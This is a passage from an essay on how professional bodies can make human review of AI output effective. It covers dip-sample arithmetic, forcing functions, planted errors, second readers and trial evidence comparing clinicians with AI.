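The risk register has to cover bias, wrong output, gaps in what the firm knows about the system, and what happens to data the firm enters. For each risk, the firm records a description, the likelihood and impact, a plan, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, progress so far and a rating such as red, amber or green. An entry could read:

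> AI lease summaries can omit unusual clauses, which could lead to a wrong valuation. In a random sample of 120 summaries, 3 were faulty. The risk is rated amber, and the firm's risk appetite is cautious. The firm plans to have a surveyor read the break and service charge clauses of every lease. It started a new sample after the supplier's June update.

The sample result makes this entry much more informative than "likelihood: medium", which a firm could copy each quarter without reading any summaries.

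Before buying a system, firms must send the supplier written questions about the system's environmental impact, the people involved in developing it, compliance with data law, permission to use personal data, the quality of the training data and the supplier's liability. If the supplier does not answer, the firm may use public information to help identify the risks.

The list omits two questions: how often the system makes mistakes on the firm's kind of work, and whether the supplier will announce changes to the model. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but the standard sets no minimum, so "no testing" appears to be an acceptable entry. To judge how much checking a tool needs, a firm should ask both questions and run its own test before signing the contract.

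### The arithmetic of dip samples

When a firm automates a task or produces a high volume of outputs, it must check randomised dip samples at regular intervals, but RICS does not generally expect a written decision on each output. The firm remains accountable for every output. The standard does not specify how large the samples should be or how often to take them.

The required size follows from the fault rate, *p*, which is the share of outputs that are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen output is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* outputs in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output, the firm needs this figure to be no more than 5%:

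(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At a fault rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the firm needs 59 outputs.

A faulty output in the sample is of no use if the reviewer doesn't notice the fault. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, a 1% fault rate looks like 0.5%, and the necessary sample doubles:

| True fault rate | Sample if reviewers notice every fault | Sample if they notice half |
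|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

By the same arithmetic, if a firm checks *n* outputs and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the same 95% level of confidence. A firm that produces 1,000 summaries a month and finds no faults in 20 of them cannot rule out a fault rate of about 15%, or 150 faulty summaries a month. The ABA opinion does not specify the size of the test set in its contract example, and a lawyer who tests 20 summaries and finds them all accurate can rule out only fault rates above about 15%.

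Large samples take a long time to check. If each check takes 20 minutes, 299 checks take about 100 hours. A firm can spread them over several months and combine the results, but only while the tool and the type of work stay the same. After a major update to the tool, the firm has to start again.

A small firm needs fewer checks than the formula gives, because the formula is meant for samples that are a small part of the total output. If four of a firm's 80 summaries are faulty, a random sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty summary. But that is more than half of the summaries, so the firm may as well check all 80.

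Random samples are also inefficient at finding faults in unusual cases. Suppose 2% of leases have an unusual break clause and the AI misreads half of those clauses. These errors affect 1% of all summaries, so a firm would need to check 299 random summaries for a 95% chance of finding one. If the firm can pick out the leases with unusual clauses, by searching the text or asking the surveyors, checking five of their summaries is enough for the same chance. Firms should add targeted checks to the random sample, not replace it, because the sample may find problems that nobody thought to target.

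Sampling measures how well the system works but protects few individual clients. If 1% of 10,000 automated valuations are wrong, 100 clients have a wrong valuation. A sample of 299 will include about three of them on average. The other 97 valuations will stay wrong unless the firm works out what caused the three errors and searches for more with the same cause. The RICS standard does not describe this step, so a guideline that allows sampling should require it. Sampling is a poor choice where a single error, such as a missed allergy in a patient's record, could do serious harm.

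### Completing the form without checking

A surveyor can satisfy the wording of the RICS requirement without opening the lease:

> This assessment assumes that the lease is complete and legible. AI can make mistakes and may be biased, which are known limitations of the technology. The remedy is review by a qualified surveyor. The summary is reliable for its intended purpose.

This entry covers all five items but could apply to any lease. An inspector who compared ten of the surveyor's files would probably notice the repeated wording. But a chatbot could write a different entry for each file, with plausible concerns and clause numbers taken from its own summary, so a specific entry is only weak evidence that the surveyor checked the summary.

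Computer records are harder to fake by accident. If the surveyor saved the decision two minutes after the AI produced the summary, or never opened the lease, nobody properly compared the two. Similar records revealed the use of AI in Howe's brief. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the file name was still "CoCounsel Skill Results" and the metadata listed "CoCounsel" as the author. However, a log can show only that someone opened a document, not that they read it.

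As well as using these clues, the judges in *Farris* ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited, explain any discrepancies and describe how he had checked each brief. A professional body can do the same with a few files at each firm. It can also have another surveyor read the lease without seeing the summary or the form, and compare the results. This is slow, but it directly tests whether the first surveyor missed something.

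Dip samples can help the firm decide whose files to reread. Suppose they show that 5% of a tool's summaries are faulty, and one surveyor has recorded 100 decisions without finding a fault. If the surveyor noticed every fault, a clean record would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. If they checked honestly but noticed only half of the faults, it would occur about 8% of the time. The record is therefore a good reason to reread some of those 100 leases, though it doesn't prove on its own that the surveyor skipped the checks.

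## Work procedures that reduce over-reliance

A surveyor who records a reliability decision after reading an AI summary can't tell what they would have noticed without the summary. Changing the order of the work might solve this, but telling the surveyor to take more care doesn't. Researchers call such changes to the work cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement and make a person reason about the problem. Medicine and aviation used them before AI, as checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis.

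### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two and look more closely where they differ. Buçinca and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 members of the public photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

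| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps cut over-reliance by a quarter, but participants given these steps still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. The last column pools three designs that did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than a 30-second wait.

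Newer experiments have tested whether it matters if doctors make a diagnosis before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose 12 skin conditions each from photographs, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In one half of the experiment, doctors answered first, and in the other they saw the AI's suggestion first. The researchers called doctors "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. Among doctors who received explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. The team had not expected to see the pattern so clearly in experienced clinicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia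 DBMI.

However, final accuracy did not depend on the order. The 19-point difference also comes from only about 40 doctors, because the researchers divided the 153 among eight groups. The measure of deference is crude too, because these doctors put the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases when working alone. Many of those labelled deferential would therefore probably have missed the two or three cases the AI got wrong anyway.

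In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found no advantage in having doctors answer before seeing the AI's opinion. Their 70 doctors scored 85% on written cases when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so the doctors had few bad suggestions to resist, and the trial is better evidence about working with a very accurate AI than about catching its errors.

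In the trial's doctor-first group, participants typed their own diagnoses into the system before it gave its opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time in that group and 3% of the time in the other. The AI was probably repeating the doctors' diagnoses, and the doctors could easily have taken this as confirmation. Professionals should therefore keep their first answer out of the prompt.

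A guideline can require professionals to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, and software can enforce this by hiding the AI's output until they have saved one. Relying on people to follow that order themselves is riskier. Six of the 43 doctors in the doctor-first group did not follow the instructions in every case, even though the researchers were collecting transcripts. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answers. Everyone in the AI-first group followed the instructions.

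Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suits tasks with a single answer, such as reading a scan or answering a yes-or-no question. A professional who asks for a draft letter or a lease summary can instead list the required points before opening it.

### Explanations and evidence

Software companies often add explanations to help users judge an AI's answer, but users can mistake reading an explanation for checking the answer. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. When people saw only the answer and a confidence figure, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6 points.

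Explanations of AI output have had mixed results for professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

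Research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 may help to reconcile these results. As Liu and Gao summarise it in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A lease summary that links each statement to a clause meets this condition, because a surveyor can read one clause much faster than 60 pages. A coloured patch on a scan may not, because it shows where the program found something but the doctor must still interpret the image.

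In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 members of the public decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on each of eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. Participants accepted 39.5% of wrong verdicts when the AI explained its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty and 35.5% when it explained nothing. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

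About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier research clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. However, explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. All the groups had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance.

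Evidence can also mislead professionals who do look at it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 mistakes but made 23 new ones.

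Doctors gave up correct answers more often when a wrong AI answer seemed well supported. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who saw no source supporting the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random, so some of these wrong answers may have been harder to recognise. Even so, doctors in this second group gave up 15 correct answers despite having decided first and examined the citations.

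A guideline can require tools that show the relevant passage beside each statement, and an auditor can confirm this by opening the program. For serious decisions, the guideline should also require a source that the AI did not choose. The auditor can then check whether that source is in the file and whether it settles the point.

### Confidence signals and softer advice

Some tools display a certainty level with their answers so that people will check doubtful ones more closely. In the fact-checking experiment, participants accepted 62.6% of verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts, which meant the certainty level did not indicate whether the AI was correct. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the AI's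 uncertain suggestions produced no significant change.

A firm should test an AI's confidence ratings before letting staff rely on them. If it checks 100 outputs marked "90% certain" and finds that only 70 are right, the ratings will lead reviewers to overlook errors. An auditor can repeat the count from the same files. A guideline should not let members skip checks on outputs the AI marks as certain unless the firm has tested the ratings this way.

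A related idea is to make AI advice less directive, so that professionals have to choose for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 228 critical care doctors. They chose fluids and drugs for up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on their group, they saw one recommended treatment, several options to consider or a list of options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

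| Advice | Optimal choices | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The most directive format, a single recommendation, did best and was significantly better than a list of options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from no advice. Doctors given a single recommendation followed it more than they should have, and about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. When it was poor, however, they also tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, and that treatment was often better than the one recommended. One doctor reported thinking about the patient for longer because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

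A professional body should ask for a trial with its own members before it requires a format that offers options instead of a recommendation. Such a format sounds more respectful of professional judgement, and a drafting committee could easily have written it into a guideline as a safeguard.

### Planted errors

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people AI output that contains known errors, and a firm can do the same. A manager inserts a few faulty outputs into normal work, records whether reviewers catch them, and removes any that get through before a client sees them.

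*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives results from such a test. Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that contradicted the other instruments. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

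These students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not trust it blindly. A professional who says "I know it makes mistakes" may therefore still follow its mistakes, and planting an error can reveal this when a questionnaire would not.

A clean dip sample can mean that the tool is good or that reviewers missed its faults, and the share of planted errors they catch would help to show which. But a handful of planted errors is not enough. By the same arithmetic as for dip samples, a reviewer who catches all five could still be missing up to 45% of such errors, and one who catches all 30 could be missing up to about 10%. A small firm would therefore have to combine results across staff or months.

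A guideline can require firms to test reviewers with planted errors, and an auditor can inspect the log of those errors and what happened to each one. The firm should tell staff that tests take place, include omissions as well as false statements, and keep planted errors out of live patient records, where they could cause harm. It should not punish individual misses, or reviewers will look for planted errors instead of reading the work.

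### Second readers

Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten should together miss only one in a hundred, if they check independently. They may not, because a reviewer who knows that somebody else is checking may check less.

In 2016, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether two people check an automated system more thoroughly than one, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they had to verify the system's diagnoses against raw data while doing two other tasks. Participants working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those who believed they shared the job with a partner checked 85. Together, the pairs covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both people had checked as often as the solo participants and chosen their checks independently, they would have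 covered about 137.

The system in the plant never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked it but could not measure missed errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

A second reader is more useful when the procedure keeps them independent. A guideline can require the second reader to save a conclusion before seeing either the AI's answer or the first reader's, and access logs will show whether this happened. It can also give the two readers different tasks, so that each is responsible for something nobody else is checking. For example, one can check the statements in a lease summary while the other reads the lease for clauses the summary left out.

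Some firms may prefer to use a second AI program as the reader. Liu and Gao tested language models that looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from another tool. When the notes falsely stated that a safety check existed, the model's detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, with a smaller, non-significant gain for another. The second program should therefore receive the original documents and test the first program's claims one at a time.

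### Accountability for the decision

Guidelines usually try to make professionals careful by telling them that they are responsible. This approach has some experimental support. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots already know that they answer for the aircraft, so a reminder may add little, and the same is probably true of doctors and lawyers.

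Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested statements about responsibility much like those in guidelines. They randomly divided 96 licensed doctors into four equal groups. Each doctor diagnosed 10 written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise the diagnosis if the AI disagreed. Doctors who read that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, almost the same as those who received no statement (59.2%). Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right in 49.6%, though this drop could be due to chance. The last group received reminders of responsibility tied to disagreements between the doctor and the AI, and were right in 71.7%.

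The null result for "full responsibility" casts doubt on the central clause of most documents in this field, which is a statement of that kind. The success of the last group is harder to interpret. The other two responsibility groups also saw prompts before their final answers, so the wording may have mattered as much as the timing. Doctors in the last group also changed their answers more often than those in the group with no statement, so their gain may have come from accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more wrong advice. Liu and Wu do not report separately how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

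A professional body could ask firms to set up their software to require a reason whenever the professional and the AI disagree. This is simple to audit because the software either requires a reason or doesn't. But Liu and Wu warn that people may stop noticing such prompts once they see them every day.

### What the procedures cost

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and, after the researchers excluded participants who had broken the procedure, 723 seconds when the doctor did. An extra 92 seconds for each of 20 patients adds about half an hour to a clinic. If the employer doesn't provide that time, the procedure could increase reliance on the AI, because Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists working against a countdown gave the AI's estimates more weight.

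People may also dislike the extra steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduced over-reliance in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, however, participants rated the forcing designs as only somewhat more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale) and were not significantly less willing to use them.

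The most serious drawback is that people reject correct advice. The forcing steps in the meal experiment greatly improved answers when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, which implies that participants did worse when the AI was right. The published averages suggest that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If it had been wrong 2% of the time, the same behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy. Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's answer can also hold on to mistakes. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, they kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the AI had offered the right one.

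A firm should count how often its staff reject good AI advice, as well as how often they accept AI errors. It should use slower procedures only for tasks where the AI makes serious mistakes often enough to justify the extra time.

### Redrafting a vague clause

"Members must exercise professional judgement" is a typical clause, and a member who accepts every AI output can claim to have obeyed it. A version that members could follow and auditors could check might read:

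> This clause applies when a member relies on AI for a conclusion that could cause serious harm if wrong. Before opening the AI's output, the member must save a provisional conclusion and a reason for it or, for a summary or draft, a list of the points it has to cover. The member must not enter any of these notes into the AI. The member must check every difference between the notes and the output, and at least one point of agreement, against a source that the AI neither wrote nor selected, and must record the passage or finding that settled each one. A member who adopts the AI's conclusion in place of their own must record evidence for the change other than the AI's explanation or stated confidence. Any second reader must save a conclusion before seeing the first reader's or the AI's. The firm must allow time for these steps, test reviewers with planted errors, and report each quarter how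 many errors they accepted and how many correct outputs they rejected.

The auditor needs a different record for each step:

| Step | What the auditor examines | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Times at which the member saved the conclusion and opened the output | The same vague sentence in every file |
| 2 | The recorded passages, in a random selection of files | The passage does not settle the point |
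| 3 | Files where the member changed their mind | The reason repeats the AI's explanation |
| 4 | The second reader's access log | The reader opened the first conclusion early |
| 5 | The planted-error log and staff workloads | No planted omissions, or nobody ever misses an error |

Suppose a pharmacist must decide whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely start the antibiotic clarithromycin. At 10:02 the pharmacist saves "Interaction likely, bleeding risk". At 10:03 they open the AI's answer, which is that there is no significant interaction. They look up warfarin in a national drug reference, find the warning and record the entry. The record is three lines long, and an auditor can confirm it without asking the pharmacist how carefully they thought.

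The pharmacist must check one point of agreement because the pharmacist and the AI can make the same mistake, and then no disagreement would prompt anyone to look. One point is a low minimum, and a hospital might require more for dangerous drugs. A member could also consult another AI tool before saving the "provisional" conclusion, and the firm's logs might not record it. Planted errors offer some protection, provided the manager places them in the approved tool's output. A reviewer who has honestly formed a view should catch most of them, regardless of the time stamps.

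## When the AI is more accurate than the professional

Professionals who review AI output can make it better or worse, though nearly every guideline assumes that they improve it. The pharmacist who looked up warfarin did improve it, by catching a dangerous interaction that the AI had missed. But reviewers also replace right answers with wrong ones. As an AI becomes more accurate, they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could mistakenly change.

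### The condition for review to help

Suppose the AI is right with probability *b*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

accuracy after review = *b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*)*c*

Without review, accuracy is *b*, so review helps only if (1 − *b*)*c* is greater than *bw*. This means *w* must be below *c*(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*.

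For example, an AI that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who corrects half of them gains 25 right answers, but loses 28 or 29 by overturning 3% of the other 950. The highest share of right answers that a reviewer can overturn before review does more harm than good is:

| AI's accuracy | If the reviewer corrects a quarter of its errors | If half | If all |
|---|---|---|---|
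| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the limits are ten times higher. So a hospital could reasonably keep a review that lowers overall accuracy if it catches missed allergies and adds only minor mistakes.

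### AI alone compared with AI plus a professional

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, but they scored barely higher than the rest, and GPT-4 alone outscored both groups. The physicians wrote their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, so the study did not quite test how well physicians review AI answers.

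In later studies, professionals saw the AI's answer directly. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians on complex kidney cases, and 53 of them saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images, then repeat the task three months later with an AI's predictions. The table also includes the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. Its published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions.

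| Study | Task | Professional alone | Professional with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Kidney diagnoses | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Yi and colleagues | Ear images | 64.1% | 90.1% | 95.0% |

In the three newer studies, AI made professionals much more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. These results support using AI but cast doubt on the value of having professionals review its output.

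Two of the studies published enough detail to apply the formula. The ear doctors corrected about half of the AI's errors, so their limit for overturning its right answers was about 2.6%. They gave a wrong final answer in about 8% of the cases the AI had right, or about 5% excluding changes that the researchers attributed to ordinary variation between readings. The dermatology doctors corrected a third of the AI's errors, so their limit was just under 5%, but they gave a wrong final answer to 10% of the questions the AI had answered correctly.

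Much of the loss came from under-reliance. In the kidney trial, clinicians who had started with a wrong answer kept it in 93 of the 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a clinician saw a wrong suggestion. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. When the AI flagged a collapsed lung that emergency physicians had missed, they ordered a follow-up scan in only 62.2% of 339 cases. Nearly a third of all responses in that survey were inconsistent, so the figure is rough.

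When the AI is accurate, experienced professionals can do worse with it than their juniors. Without AI, the otology professors were the most accurate group, at 78.7%, compared with 65.0% for senior residents. With AI, the professors reached 89.7% and the senior residents 93.8%, partly because the professors accepted its answer less often when they disagreed. There were only three professors, but a guideline that lets senior staff override AI more freely may give that freedom to the people most likely to override it wrongly.

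These tests probably overstate how well the AI compares with professionals. Yi and colleagues left out images on which two specialists had disagreed, and the writers of a test case have already selected the relevant facts. The ear doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image, too little time for the careful review that guidelines ask for.

### When people add something

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination of human and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

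A review by Vaccaro and colleagues describes an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone were only 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. The reviewers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

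In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative because no experiment compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. But many professionals also work without feedback, such as a surveyor who may never learn that a lease summary was wrong.

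Some newer comparisons are also less discouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between physicians using AI and the AI alone, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

Another approach is to combine the professional's and the AI's independent answers, so that neither overrules the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different errors. The gain depends on how many of the AI's errors people can correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right and the AI was wrong on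 only 8.9% of items, and simply combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

### Less review in Swedish breast screening

The large Swedish screening trial described earlier tested reduced human review on real patients. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in the trial, the AI used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the two years after screening, 82 women in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had not found, compared with 93 in the standard group.

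That difference could be due to chance, but Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, significantly more than the 73.8% detected without it, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also had no group read by AI alone, so it supports reducing the review of low-risk images but not removing radiologists.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

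### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A professional body can accept this evidence and still require human involvement, because clients need somebody who can explain a decision and answer for it. Strong and colleagues point out that World Health Organization guidance and the EU AI Act both expect people to oversee medical AI, though researchers have seldom tested whether this improves accountability.

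Values are a stronger reason, because accuracy scores don't measure them. An AI may correctly identify the treatment that offers the longest life when the patient would prefer one that lets them stay at home. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) scored treatment plans against published recommendations, but acknowledged that doctors often have good reasons to depart from these, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences. Obtaining informed consent also requires a person.

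An AI with high average accuracy can still fail on rare cases. If it is right 99% of the time but misdiagnoses every patient with an unusual condition, a doctor who recognises that condition is worth keeping even if they add a few errors elsewhere.

None of these reasons requires a professional to recheck every output. Consent and values require a conversation before the decision, and rare cases require a way to identify them. Responsibility requires a named person who can justify relying on the tool, which they could do by citing good test results. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the widespread claim that putting a human "in the loop" automatically ensures oversight and improves performance. A hospital that keeps a doctor's signature for accountability should tell patients why, because they will otherwise assume that the signature makes the result more accurate.

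### Matching review to measured performance

Another position is that a firm should review output only as much as its own results justify. Some health services already use AI without specialist review of each result. Sánchez describes a system that screens for diabetic eye disease on its own. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease.

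The AI's confidence can help divide the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence made fact-checking more accurate than relying on either alone. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a similar division, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. In an experiment by his team with 227 radiologists, AI assistance had brought no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

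Measuring reviewers precisely enough is difficult. Suppose a firm finds that its staff wrongly overturned 4 of 200 right answers, or 2%. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, so the firm cannot tell whether it exceeds a limit of 2.6%. Small firms would have to pool their results, which a professional body is well placed to organise. Some outcomes also take years to appear, as the cancers in the Swedish trial did.

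### A duty to use AI

If professionals do better work with AI, a client could argue that failing to use it was negligent. In Opinion 512, the American Bar Association considered it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use generative AI to complete some tasks competently. It did not impose such a duty, but it told lawyers to learn enough about relevant tools to make an informed choice about using them.

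US law has a precedent in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. An appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Such radios were not yet standard in the trade, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The evidence is stronger for requiring professionals to consult AI than for requiring them to follow its advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that nine primary care doctors matched the recommendations in 50.5% of cases when working alone and 70.0% after seeing an AI's advice. But their paper also cites a randomised trial in real clinics, where AI support improved treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failures over the next 14 days. Clients would also struggle to prove that AI would have changed the outcome, since clinicians in the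 kidney trial ignored the AI's correct suggestions about half the time.

For now, a professional body could reasonably require members to consider AI for tasks where trials in actual practice have shown a benefit, and to have a reason if they decide against using it. A client's refusal or the lack of a secure tool would be a good reason. In breast screening, any such duty should fall on the health service, because an individual radiologist cannot reorganise how a hospital reads its scans.

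### Rules that depend on the task and the model

A professional body cannot settle the right amount of review once and for all. When Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models, the share of plans that matched recommendations rose from 71.6% with the weakest model to 83.1% with the newest. The models were better at listing possible diagnoses than at choosing treatments. They also scored 11.1 points higher on American versions of cases than on international ones, so a British regulator should be wary of American test results.

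A new version of an AI can also be better at one part of a task but not another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of a mammography program. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging cancers that appeared between screenings. The Swedish trial used the older version.

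A guideline can deal with this by keeping the principles in its main text and the amount of review in a schedule that lists each task and model version. Before a firm reduces review, it should test the AI alone, its staff alone and both together on the same cases, including rare and local ones. The schedule could then work like this:

| Test result | Review for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reviewers improve the results | Review every output |
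| Reviewers make the results worse, and the AI's errors are minor | Check a random sample |
| Reviewers make the results worse overall but catch dangerous errors | Review the kinds of case where those errors occur |
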